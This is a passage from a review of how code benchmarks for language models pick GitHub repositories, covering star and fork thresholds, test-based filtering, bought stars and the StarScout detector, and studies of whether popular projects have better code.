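Finally, Maj and colleagues believe that researchers use stars because other researchers do. Published papers set the standard for later ones, and reviewers come to expect it. The checklist by Cao and colleagues, which cites stars and forks as example criteria for judging a data source, may strengthen the habit.

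### Tests that still run

A benchmark that scores answers by running tests needs projects whose tests still work, often in a version several years old. Somebody has to install the right version of every library the project depends on, build the project and find the command that starts the tests. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the most labour-intensive step in making such a benchmark, and cite an earlier dataset whose makers spent more than 200 hours on it. They gave the job to an AI agent, and their figures show how few projects reached the end:

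| Condition | Python repositories left |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 stars | 8,577 |
| More than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks, at least 60% Python | 3,316 |
| Valid open-source licence | 2,609 |
| At least one usable task | 93 |

A usable task needed the same components as one in SWE-bench, with an issue from 2024 or later. The agent also had to get the project running and obtain the same test results each time. Only 3.6% of the 2,609 repositories yielded a usable task. Some of the loss must be due to the date rule rather than the tests.

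The pool shrinks under other star rules too. Badertdinov and colleagues used much lower thresholds and went from about 21,000 repositories to 3,617, and from 580,000 possible tasks to 32,079. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) started with 87 Rust projects that had over 1,000 stars and extensive tests, and finished with 34. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks from phone apps, required 400 stars, and each project's latest version also had to build and run its tests in a clean environment.

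CRBugBench uses three language models, rather than tests, to judge whether a review mentions the known bug. Each project still had to build, but 98 of the 106 chosen projects made it into the benchmark. The chosen projects were all large and busy, which probably helped.

The excluded projects are unlikely to be a random sample. *SWE-Next* (2026) covers only Python repositories with a stable test command, a set-up that fits in a container (a sealed copy of the software environment) and a manageable running time. These limits are meant to avoid failures caused by "unusual build systems or non-standard test harnesses". Software that needs special hardware or takes all night to test would presumably be excluded, however many stars it had.

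Whether a project survives also depends on the tool that installs it. In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) ran their own system and a version of an earlier one on the same 2,377 Python pull requests, and theirs produced about 137% more usable tasks.

Even among projects that survive, the filtering changes the balance. Jimenez and colleagues collected similar numbers of pull requests from Django, a framework for building websites, and Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Their filters kept far more of Django's:

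| Project | Pull requests collected | Share of all collected | Tasks kept | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 18% | 850 | 37% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 18% | 184 | 8% |

Django counts more than four times as much as Matplotlib because Django's pull requests met the conditions more often. Nobody chose this weighting, but it benefits a model that is good at Django.

Code2Bench tests single functions, so it doesn't need to run whole projects, but it has to filter more strictly. It started with about 1.17 million Python functions from 220 repositories and kept the roughly 40,000 (3.4%) that were self-contained or depended only on approved libraries. It then filtered for complexity, variety and interest, and kept only functions whose automatically generated tests exercised every branch, meaning every path that an if-statement opens. The final 411 Python tasks average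 about 20 lines of code. The paper acknowledges that the branch requirement removes functions with complicated error handling or safeguards against situations that should never arise, both of which occur in real software. Code2Bench took care over domains and random draws when choosing repositories, but its tasks come only from the small part of each repository that works on its own.

### What makers check, and what they pass on

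Choosing good projects doesn't remove the need to check the data that comes out of them. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, an earlier and smaller version of their survey, examined 274 code benchmarks with the checklist they call How2Bench. They counted how makers had checked the quality of their data:

| Method | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Manual check | 22.6% |
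| Running the code | 2.2% |
| Check by a language model | 1.5% |
| Other, such as stars or rules of thumb | 5.8% |

Nearly 70% of the benchmarks had no quality check. The figure is 46% in the larger version of the survey, which may reflect better practice in recent benchmarks or a different way of counting. Few makers seem to offer stars as their quality check (5.8%, or about 16 benchmarks), however often they use stars to pick projects.

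About 80% of the 274 benchmarks did nothing about contamination or didn't consider it, and 62% either left duplicates in or said nothing about them. Lopes and colleagues, whose work Maj and colleagues summarise, found that in some programming languages up to 95% of code files on GitHub were copies of other files. Selecting projects by stars reduces the duplication but doesn't eliminate it. Duplicates in a benchmark give extra weight to whatever code people copied most.

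A wrong answer or faulty test in one benchmark can also reappear in later ones, since more than 18% of the benchmarks that Cao and colleagues examined had served as a source of data for others. Later benchmarks can inherit the choice of projects in the same way. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists several benchmarks whose tasks come from SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-Perf, with 140 tasks about making code run faster. Yang and colleagues mention another, CR-Bench, which traces SWE-bench's fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and uses those changes to test code review. Although these benchmarks measure different skills, their projects all come from a list of Python packages that people were downloading in August 2023.

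## What do stars and forks record, and can they be bought?

A star costs a GitHub user one click, and GitHub doesn't ask for a reason. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, put the question to developers. They took the 5,000 repositories with the most stars in January 2017 and looked up the last person to star each one. After dropping stars more than six months old and people who would have received two emails, they wrote to 4,370 developers, and 791 replied. The question was open, so one answer could give several reasons:

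| Reason for starring | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| To show appreciation | 52.5% |
| To bookmark the repository | 51.1% |
| Because they use or have used it | 36.7% |
| Because somebody recommended it | 4.6% |
| Don't know or don't remember | 0.6% |

Only about a third of the respondents mentioned using the software. The true share of users may be higher, since someone who wrote "I like it" may also use it. But a star used as a bookmark often marks software that the developer plans to try and may never use. One developer explained, "I starred it because I wanted to try using it later." Stars that show appreciation can also be given for minor reasons. One respondent starred a repository "because it looks nice".

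Even so, 73% of developers in the same survey said they consider a project's star count before using or contributing to it, and one wrote that the count "tells about project quality". A high count can therefore lead to more stars, because it attracts users, some of whom star the project.

Promotion also affects how many stars a project gains. In a second survey, Borges and Valente asked 115 developers why their projects had gained stars at the rate they did. Among those whose projects had grown fast, 22 of 34 credited active promotion. For projects with sudden, "viral" growth, 16 of 22 credited posts on social media, mostly on the technology forum Hacker News, and six mentioned the quality of the code or documentation. One viral repository, which holds the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer, gained 19,270 stars in two weeks, presumably from people who had no use for the software.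 Borges and Valente warn researchers that choosing projects by stars may favour good marketing over good engineering. Choosing by stars also brings in repositories that are not software, since 8.6% of their 5,000 repositories were tutorials, books, lists of links and the like.

Both surveys are from 2017 and cover only very popular repositories. People who star obscure projects may have different reasons, such as knowing the author.

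### What a fork adds

Forking a project takes more commitment than starring it, at least in principle. A developer who wants to change somebody else's project usually forks it, edits the copy and offers the changes back in a pull request. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) therefore selected projects by forks in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, arguing that a fork "signifies an intent to modify the original code", whereas a star may be only a bookmark. Forks suited their study because it examined how quickly projects merge pull requests.

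Forks alone did not give them a clean list, however. They picked ten projects for each of ten programming languages by ranking the 100 most-forked by merged pull requests, but first had to remove code samples, interview study guides and other unsuitable repositories by hand. People may also fork a project intending to change its code and then never do so. Borges and Valente note that most repositories on GitHub are forks, and that these have very little activity.

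Some projects attract forks for reasons specific to the project. Only 28 of the 5,000 repositories Borges and Valente studied had more forks than stars. One of them, Spoon-Knife, is a tutorial on how to fork a repository. Another is the puzzle game 2048, which many people copied to make their own versions.

Across the 5,000 repositories, the rank correlation between stars and forks was 0.558. A rank correlation compares the order of the projects on the two counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Squaring it gives 0.31, so one ranking accounts for a little under a third of the variation in the other. Stars correlated about as strongly with the number of contributors (0.502), less with commits (0.439) and hardly at all with age (0.05). These repositories are all among the most popular, so the figures may differ for GitHub as a whole.

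Forks therefore add some information to stars, mainly about how many people wanted a copy of the code.

### Do stars track use?

Even if stars don't directly measure quality, they might still show which software people use. Koch, Klein and Johns (2024) tested this in *The Fault in Our Stars*, a different paper from the one with the same title by Maj and colleagues. Nobody has a count of every running copy of every program, so Koch and colleagues used two substitutes.

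The first was downloads from the registries, the sites from which developers install ready-made packages. Koch and colleagues collected 925,978 packages in three languages, each with at least 1,000 downloads and a link to a GitHub repository. They then compared stars with downloads using *distance correlation*, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 and can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. The calculation is slow, so they ran it on samples of 10,000 packages.

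| Language | Packages | Median stars | Correlation of stars and downloads | Many downloads, few stars | Many stars, few downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 90,882 | 2 | 0.47 | 25.4% | 0.4% |
| Ruby | 108,409 | 2 | 0.33 | 20.9% | 1.8% |
| JavaScript | 726,687 | 3 | 0.14 | 6.9% | 6.4% |

For the last two columns, they plotted the packages on logarithmic scales and divided each plot into four quadrants.

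About a quarter of the PHP packages and a fifth of the Ruby packages have many downloads but few stars. Koch and colleagues think these are mostly small utilities that other packages depend on. When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches that package's direct and indirect dependencies, so the developer may never learn their names or visit their GitHub pages. The JavaScript package trim-right-x, a small text utility, has 7.8 million downloads and no stars. A benchmark that requires a minimum number of stars would exclude such packages, even though much other software depends on them.

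JavaScript also has many packages with the opposite pattern. A website can load a JavaScript library straight from a hosting service or keep its own copy, and the registry's download count includes neither. So a library can be used on thousands of sites but have few recorded downloads.

Download counts can also be far higher than the number of users. Many companies' servers rebuild and test software after every change, downloading the same packages each time. Updates and trial installations count as well. This also applies to the list of Python packages that SWE-bench started from, though a package is unlikely to reach the top 100 by accident.

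Faulty links between packages and repositories probably explain part of why the correlation is weak. The charting library Highcharts had 165 million downloads but appeared to have only 203 stars, because its package linked to a secondary repository used for distribution. Its main repository had 11,683 stars. A Ruby package with 1,953 downloads appeared to have about 217,000 stars, because it listed the repository of React, Facebook's library for building web pages, as its own. In JavaScript, 4.6% of the packages shared a repository with others.

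Another reason not to apply these figures directly to benchmarks is that half of the packages have no more than two or three stars, so the correlations largely describe software that few benchmark makers would consider. Koch and colleagues' plots show a closer relationship between stars and downloads among the larger PHP projects and, less clearly, among the larger Ruby ones. They saw no such improvement for JavaScript.

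For the second substitute, Koch and colleagues looked for JavaScript libraries on live websites. A site sends its JavaScript to each visitor's browser, so a program can search that code for a library's characteristic error messages or file names. They wrote or adapted such checks for 58 libraries and tried them on the home pages of the 100,000 most popular websites, though their program reached only about 71% of them. The number of sites on which they found a library had a distance correlation of 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads.

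That is much better than 0.14, but the 58 libraries are not typical. They all run in the browser, and each needed features distinctive enough to recognise, which favours large and complex libraries. Their stars and downloads had a correlation of 0.52. With so few libraries, the gap between 0.61 and 0.63 is too small to show that downloads are the better measure.

Even within this group, stars can put projects in the wrong order:

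| Library | Stars | Websites where found |
|---|---|---|
| React | 216,468 | 17,736 |
| Svelte | 74,523 | 4 |
| jQuery | 58,170 | 48,755 |
| jQuery Migrate | 1,966 | 9,775 |

jQuery, which dates from 2006, has about a quarter of React's stars but turned up on almost three times as many sites. jQuery Migrate helps old jQuery code run with newer versions, a useful job that excites nobody. The figure for Svelte is probably much too low, because Svelte converts a developer's code into ordinary JavaScript before the site goes live and leaves little to recognise. A benchmark maker who wanted typical website code and picked by stars would take React well before jQuery. That may be right for new websites, but much of the web is old.

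### The market in stars

Stars can also be bought, so they don't always come from people interested in the project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists merchants found through a Google search whose prices started at $0.10 a star, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Some promised delivery within hours. Developers also use exchanges to star each other's projects, and companies have offered gifts in return for stars. GitHub forbids all three practices.

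At ten cents each, the 500 stars that Code2Bench requires would cost $50, and the 1,000 that SWE-bench-Live requires would cost $100. People seldom buy stars to get a project into a benchmark. Start-ups buy them to impress investors, who sometimes treat stars as a sign of demand. Job applicants buy them to improve their profiles, and criminals buy them to make malware look like a trusted project.

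He and colleagues built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on data from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub events. The data covered July 2019 to December 2024 and contained 326 million stars. To deliver stars on time, a merchant must either create throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts. Each method leaves a trace, and StarScout looks for both before filtering the results.

1. **Throwaway accounts.** StarScout finds accounts that have starred one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Some belong to real people who signed up, starred a friend's project and lost interest. To reduce such mistakes, it ignores any repository with fewer than 50 of these stars.

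2. **Accounts that act together.** Here StarScout searches for a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from at least half of the minimum group size (0.5 × 50 = 25 accounts) within 30 days. The 30 days can fall at a different time for each repository. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a method that Facebook has used against fake "likes". It starts from one repository and repeatedly adjusts the dates and the membership to find the largest suspicious group around it.

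3. **Repositories that benefited.** Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a suspicious star doesn't prove that the project's owner bought it. StarScout reports a *campaign* only if a repository had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's total, and if such stars exceed 10% of all those it ever received.

The first two steps found six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. The third narrowed the results to 18,617 repositories with campaigns, 301,000 participating accounts and 3.81 million stars. Campaigns were rare before 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak, in July 2024, nearly 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a campaign. But fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month.

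### How reliable is the detector?

A detector can miss fake stars or flag real ones. To estimate how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues checked it against the Stargazer Ghost Network, a known malware operation in which 15,672 suspicious accounts had promoted 847 repositories. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. It did well on this malware operation, but the result doesn't show how well it would detect a start-up that buys 300 stars from more careful merchants.

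False accusations are harder to count, because nobody can look at a star and tell whether money changed hands. He and colleagues checked instead how many of the suspects had since disappeared from GitHub:

| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison sample | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Any suspected fake stars | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Campaigns only | 90.4% | 57.1% |

The differences are large and grow after the third step, which suggests that the filter removes many innocent cases. But GitHub may have deleted most of these repositories for spreading malware, regardless of their stars. The check is least informative for the 1,783 repositories still online, the only ones a benchmark could use. He and colleagues acknowledge that some repositories may be innocent, and they avoid naming any that aren't plainly malicious.

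The third step also makes the detector less likely to catch large projects. A project with 20,000 genuine stars would need more than 2,222 fake ones to pass the 10% mark, since

2,222 / (20,000 + 2,222) ≈ 10%.

The owner of a large repository could buy 2,000 stars without StarScout reporting a campaign, so the finding that campaigns mostly involve small repositories is partly a result of how StarScout defines a campaign.

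### Who buys stars, and does it work?

GitHub doesn't keep deleted repositories, so He and colleagues had only the names of the 90% that were gone. Common words in those names included "free", "crack", "adobe", "bot", "wallet" and "roblox". They infer from the names and from similar repositories still online that most of the deleted ones were malware posing as pirated software, cryptocurrency tools or game cheats.

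They sorted the survivors by reading their introductory pages. Two of their groups are the 229 repositories linked to packages in a public registry, and a random sample of 299 from those that had neither a linked package nor a place on GitHub's Trending page:

| Kind of repository | Linked to a package | Other survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 9.6% | 31.1% |
| AI and language models | 15.7% | 15.1% |
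| Blockchain | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Web frameworks | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| Basic utilities | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| Tools and applications | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demos | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Databases | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Other | 7.4% | 5.0% |

The first column matters more because published packages are closer to what benchmark makers look for. Most of these repositories appear to hold real software in ordinary categories, but few other projects seem to depend on them. About 70% of the 738 linked packages had no dependents in the registry.

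To see whether bought stars attract real ones, He and colleagues compared each repository's monthly gain in real stars with its gains in earlier months, using a statistical model that allows for lasting differences between repositories. The coefficients give the percentage change in new real stars that goes with 1% more stars earlier on:

| Kind of star | One month later | Two months later | After that |
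|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Fake stars are associated with a small rise in real stars for two months, then a small fall. He et al. warn that the fake stars may not cause these changes. For instance, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that loses people's interest.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) avoid that problem with an experiment that chose projects at random. From 622 newly listed Python packages, they selected 100 to receive stars from people they knew, and for 25 of those they also bought 50 stars each. The median package in the 25 started with about zero stars and gained 69 more than the comparison group. Over the next five months, they found no detectable effect on downloads, forks, pull requests or issues, and no sign of extra genuine stars. Both the number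 of stars bought per package and the group of 25 were small, so the experiment doesn't exclude an effect from a larger campaign.

Downloads were just as easy to inflate. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to download 4,823 packages 100 times each. The official counts rose, and four months later the median package was still 72 to 75 downloads ahead of the comparison group, with no sign that the extra downloads had attracted real users.

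These results are less reassuring for automatic selection than for developers, who can read the documentation and try the software before relying on it. A script that selects every Python repository with over 1,000 stars on GitHub will include those that passed the threshold with bought stars, because it checks only the star count.

### Developments in 2026

Criminals have continued to use fake stars. In *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper*, Mascellino (2026) reported on malware that steals cryptocurrency and hides behind fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. In December, Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* ("A new malicious repository every 30 seconds"), described a wave of malicious repositories that targeted gamers on GitHub and the AI platform Hugging Face, with hundreds of thousands of stars as part of the deception. Forks can be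 faked too. An earlier study by He et al. found that 7.5% of the accounts in campaigns mostly starred and forked, probably because some merchants sell both. In *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, Neely (2026) described a campaign, investigated by the security firm Island, in which attackers faked stars, forks and commit histories for 88 repositories.

Evidence that stars were bought is much less clear for large, legitimate projects. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined 15 well-known frameworks for building AI agents in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*. They flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the repository gained at least 50 stars in the same hour. These criteria flagged 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, and 16.8% of those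 of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent. They say explicitly that they have not shown that anyone bought these stars.

AutoGPT's flagged stars have an innocent explanation. The project became famous in April 2023 and gained 111,967 stars that month, so 61% of all its stars arrived in busy hours. About 28% came from empty profiles and 3% from new accounts. If these three conditions were independent, about 18% of its stars would meet at least two of them by chance, slightly more than the share that was flagged. Langflow's flagged share is well above the 16% expected by chance. This is partly because new accounts tend to have empty profiles, but it is still odd that 27% of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old. Zhang, Menon and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have drawn attention to the project, but they leave the question open.

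In their data, a large star count is also a poor guide to how many people contribute code, whether or not the stars are genuine. LangChain, another framework, has 41 code contributors per 1,000 stars, while AutoGPT has about nine and Langflow about five.

GitHub does act against fake stars and malicious repositories. When Shen and colleagues checked their 25 packages again, the median star count had fallen from about 70 to 22, which suggests that GitHub had removed the bought stars. All 130 phishing repositories that He and colleagues reported were gone by August 2025. The same team had also seen malicious repositories that had lost their stars but were still online, so GitHub may not always connect fake stars with malicious repositories.

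Outsiders have lost much of the data they need to check for fake stars. In June 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to list who had starred it. The change broke tools that chart star growth (Tianzhou, *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data*, 2026). In September, citing users' privacy, GitHub began to provide daily star counts without account names (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). Anyone can again see when a project gained its stars, but StarScout needs data on which accounts gave them. StarScout's other source, GH Archive, has recorded almost nothing but code uploads since mid-2025, so it heavily undercounts stars and forks, according to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*. *Weaponizing the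 Commons* (2026), a study of abuse on GitHub, still adopts StarScout for fake stars, but nobody could now repeat the original survey on recent GH Archive data.

### Do bought stars reach benchmarks?

Probably very few repositories with bought stars end up in benchmarks. Nearly 84% of the repositories with star-buying campaigns were active for less than ten days, and only 1.2% had a link to a published package. Most benchmarks built from GitHub issues need months of activity, merged pull requests and tests that run, and accounts run by star sellers rarely produce any of these. Repositories with bought stars also seem rare in commercial software. The security company Socket, which worked with He and colleagues, checked about two million lists of the components in its customers' programs and raised an alert for 283.

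A star threshold alone does little to exclude repositories with bought stars. Of the 738 packages linked to campaigns, a quarter belong to repositories with at least 1,235 stars, enough to meet the star minimum of Code2Bench, Multi-SWE-bench or SWE-bench-Live. The requirements for tests and activity would exclude most of these repositories. The risk is greater when a benchmark relies more heavily on a low star threshold. RealBench's threshold of ten stars, for example, is below the smallest order that most merchants accept. The risk is also greater for benchmarks of AI or blockchain software, because campaigns are common in those fields.

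If a real project with some bought stars gets into a benchmark, its code and bug reports are still authentic and the tasks may be perfectly good, but its star count is less reliable as evidence. Benchmark makers can look for sudden jumps in daily star counts, as Borges and Valente recommended before the market for bought stars became so large. A jump is a reason to look more closely at a project, but AutoGPT and the Apollo 11 code both had enormous jumps, and counts alone cannot distinguish bought stars from those attracted by a popular post.

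## Do popular projects have better code?

Stars could plausibly indicate quality for two reasons. Popular projects have many users and contributors, who together should find more faults than a single author would. Developers also prefer code they can read and change, so well-written projects should attract more developers. Both reasons could hold even if hardly anyone looks at the code before starring a project, because software that keeps failing will lose users and therefore future stars.

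Researchers still use popularity to select projects for quality. For *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices*, Kupari, Giacaman and Terragni (2026) wanted high-quality Java projects and selected them in order of star count, calling stars "the best proxy for popularity and, consequently, quality". They expected popular projects to have better code, more contributors and better maintenance.

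In *An empirical study of Java code improvements based on Stack Overflow*, Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) accept that stars alone are a weak guide to code quality, but believe that combining them with forks and watchers (users who ask GitHub to notify them of a project's activity) could make a trustworthy one. They ranked 20,976 Java projects on each count. They called a project "high-popularity" only if it was in the top quarter on all three counts, and "low-popularity" only if it was in the bottom quarter on all three. They put projects in the middle half on every count in a third group and discarded the rest, which left 10,673 projects across the three groups.

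This protects against oddities in a single count, such as a tutorial that tells its readers to fork it. But all three counts go up when a project becomes well known, so their agreement may show only that it is well known. Suppose, as an invented example, that quality explains 10% of the variation in each count, fame explains 50%, and accidents peculiar to that count explain the other 40%, all independently. One count then has a correlation with quality of √0.1, or about 0.32. Averaging the three counts cuts the accidental part to a third, and the correlation rises to

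√(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4/3)) ≈ 0.37.

Even a hundred such counts could not take it above √(0.1/0.6), or about 0.41, because averaging doesn't remove the fame they share.

### Different kinds of quality

Whether popular projects have better code also depends on what "better" means. Studies of code quality measure at least four things:

- **Readable structure:** a program looks for long functions, repeated passages, missing comments and the like.
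- **Few bugs:** researchers count bug reports or bug fixes.
- **Security:** a scanner looks for known kinds of weakness.
- **Good tests:** researchers measure how much of the code the tests run, or how many deliberately planted faults they catch.

A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. Wiratsin and colleagues compared 128 pieces of code from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, before and after programmers edited them. None of 19 measures of structure changed significantly, and the small changes mostly made the code longer and more complicated. Yet when the researchers looked at real projects containing code similar to the old versions, they judged that about half of the suggested edits (391 of 793) would improve it. A typical edit might add a check for a missing value, which makes a function safer but slightly longer, so a tool that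 scores only structure would give the project a lower score.

### Is popular code better structured?

The most direct test is *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (Roehm, Veihelmann and colleagues, 2018). It examined ten common beliefs about maintainable code, including that such code attracts more forks and is more popular, as measured by stars.

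The study started with about 1.1 million GitHub repositories that had some code in C, C++, C#, Java or JavaScript, a description or README, and no sign of being a fork. The researchers downloaded repositories from this list in random order and kept those with at least 10,000 lines. They dropped any in which 75% or more of the code was duplicated, because most of these held several copies of the same program. The final sample had 6,897 repositories and 402 million lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Before measuring the code, they removed as many tests, copied libraries and generated files as they could.

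They then calculated five percentages for each repository, all of which are worse when higher. The table gives the median for each and the p-values for its relationship with forks and stars. (A method is a named block of code that does one job.)

| Measure | What it counts | Median | p-value, forks | p-value, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | Lines in repeated passages of ten or more statements | 8% | 0.12 | 0.021 |
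| Missing comments | Public parts of the code with no explanation | 72% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Long files | Lines in files of more than 750 lines | 37% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Long methods | Lines in methods of more than 75 lines | 18% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Deep nesting | Lines in methods with about five or more layers of conditions and loops | 3% | 0.91 | 0.56 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed in the sample if none existed in the population. Roehm and colleagues accepted a relationship only if its p-value was below 0.01. None of the ten relationships met this threshold, so they rejected both beliefs.

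The figure of 0.021 for duplicated code and stars would have passed the looser threshold of 0.05 that many researchers use. Roehm and colleagues kept to their own threshold, counted the result as no link and did not discuss it further. This seems right, because ten tests give chance ten opportunities. If the tests were independent and no relationship existed, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.021 or lower would be

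1 − 0.979¹⁰ ≈ 19%.

The paper also doesn't report the direction of the relationship, so even a reader who accepts the 0.021 can't tell whether projects with more stars had more or less duplicated code.

With nearly 7,000 repositories, the study could have detected quite weak relationships. A linear correlation of only about 0.03 (2.58/√6,897) would reach the 0.01 significance threshold, and it would explain about 0.1% of the variation. A strong linear relationship between stars and any of the five measures is therefore unlikely in this group of projects.

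Popularity and code quality may still be linked across GitHub as a whole. The requirement of 10,000 lines removed most small exercises and abandoned experiments, which probably contain a lot of bad code and have very few stars. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, because hardly any of them are short, but it matters a great deal to who becomes a professional. Stars could likewise separate serious projects from exercises without ranking the serious ones.

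The sample also contains little information about very popular projects. Most of the repositories had no stars, half had 40 commits or fewer, and about half had only one contributor. The most popular had 19,200 stars, but the paper doesn't report how many had over 500, so a benchmark maker can't use it to judge whether projects with 5,000 stars have cleaner code than projects with 500. The sample leaves out Python, the language of many code benchmarks, and its list of repositories dates from March 2016.

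Even so, the result counts against BinMetric's use of stars and forks to measure quality. BinMetric's definition of quality includes structure and organisation, which are close to what Roehm and colleagues measured. Their sample included more than 2,000 C repositories, and they found no detectable relationship between either stars or forks and any of the five measures.

Kupari and colleagues provide the information about popular projects that Roehm and colleagues lack, though only for Java. They checked 1,036 projects, each with at least 1,814 stars, against Google's Java style guide and some other good practices, and found many violations. In 45% of the projects, at least 5% of class names broke the rules. In 27%, at least 5% of error-handling blocks were empty, so the program would carry on as if nothing had happened. Documentation was even worse. Other rules, such as marking methods that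 override an inherited version, were rarely broken.

A name that breaks Google's rules may be perfectly clear, but an empty error handler can hide a real fault. Popular projects evidently don't always have tidy code, but Kupari and colleagues can't say whether they are more likely to have it, because the study didn't compare them with less popular projects.

### Do popular projects have fewer bugs?

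Wiratsin and colleagues did compare projects at different levels of popularity. They searched the 10,673 Java projects for code that resembled an old version of a Stack Overflow answer, and checked by hand whether the later edits to that answer would improve the project. They expected to find fewer such improvements in popular projects, on the assumption that these had better code to begin with. They found more. Popular projects are also much larger, however, and dividing by the amount of code reverses the result:

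| Popularity | Projects | Average lines of code | Improvements found | Per 100 projects | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,103 | 18,454 | 44 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| Medium | 5,073 | 45,676 | 137 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| High | 3,497 | 112,897 | 210 | 6.0 | 0.53 |

The last column is calculated from their published figures, and it weakly supports a link between popularity and better code. The popular projects had about half as many outdated pieces of code per line as the unpopular ones, but barely fewer than the middle group.

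This is weak evidence in either direction. The search could find only faults that somebody had posted on Stack Overflow and later corrected, which must be a tiny fraction of all the faults in these projects. Counting only bug fixes, the rates per million lines are 0.13, 0.06 and 0.09, with no steady trend, and one popular project accounts for 12 of the 37 bug fixes in its group. A few enormous projects also strongly affect the average size. The comparison is more useful as a warning that raw fault counts will nearly always make popular projects look worse, because they have more code.

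The idea that many users find more bugs is known as Linus's law, in the words "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, tested it with a measure that allows for the amount of work done on a project, namely the share of its commits that fix bugs. They wrote a program that recognises bug fixes from the messages developers attach to their commits. It catches about 84% of real fixes and wrongly flags about 4.2% of other commits, so they corrected for both errors:

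share of fixes = (share flagged − 0.042) / (0.84 − 0.042).

The study measured the share of commits that fixed bugs in 7,557 GitHub projects with at least 200 commits in 2019, treating a low share as a sign of good code. The share was 20% in the median project, 6% or less in the best tenth of projects, and 39% or more in the worst tenth.

For six organisations and communities with a reputation for high standards, they then compared the projects in the top 5% by stars (at least 7,481) with the rest:

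| Source | Projects with most stars | Share of commits that fix bugs | Other projects | Share of commits that fix bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 32% | 66 | 25% |
| Facebook | 9 | 30% | 9 | 27% |
| Apache | 10 | 37% | 35 | 26% |
| Angular | 3 | 49% | 32 | 37% |
| Kubernetes | 3 | 21% | 3 | 16% |
| TensorFlow | 5 | 26% | 26 | 20% |

In all six, the popular projects spent a larger share of their commits on fixing bugs, so they have worse code by Amit and Feitelson's own measure. Amit and Feitelson instead conclude that large communities are better at finding bugs, because they think it unlikely that the best-known projects fall below their organisation's usual standard.

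The data are consistent with popular projects having either better or worse code than less popular ones. Google's less popular projects, for example, have 25 fixes per 100 commits. If developers find 60% of the bugs in those projects, there are about 42 bugs per 100 commits, and 17 remain. Google's popular projects have 32 fixes per 100 commits. If they have just as many bugs, people found 77% of the bugs and only 10 remain. But if people find 60% there too, the popular projects have 53 bugs and 21 remain. Amit and Feitelson choose between these explanations by assuming that popular projects are at least as good as the rest. They may be right, but a benchmark maker would want evidence that popular projects are at least as good.

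The groups are also small, and the popular projects may differ from the others in size or age. Whatever the explanation, projects with many recorded bug fixes suit benchmarks like SWE-bench because each fix is a possible task. That is a good practical reason to use popular projects, even if their code is no better.

### Forks and security

The most recent security evidence is about forks. In *GitHub Template Repositories*, Da Silva, Abbassi and colleagues (2026) ran SonarQube, a widely used code-checking tool, on 13,381 templates (repositories that developers copy to start new projects) in five languages. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of forks from the effects of size, age, ownership and recent activity.

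The results depended on the language. In JavaScript and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with type checks), templates with more forks had more bugs, vulnerabilities and untidy code. For each step up a logarithmic scale of forks, the expected number of problems was 20% to 129% higher, depending on the kind of problem. In Python, forks were linked only to bugs, with 57% fewer expected per step. Da Silva and colleagues also had data on stars, but describe no relationship between stars and these problems. They advise developers choosing a template to look beyond stars and forks to things like documentation and whether the libraries it uses are up to date.

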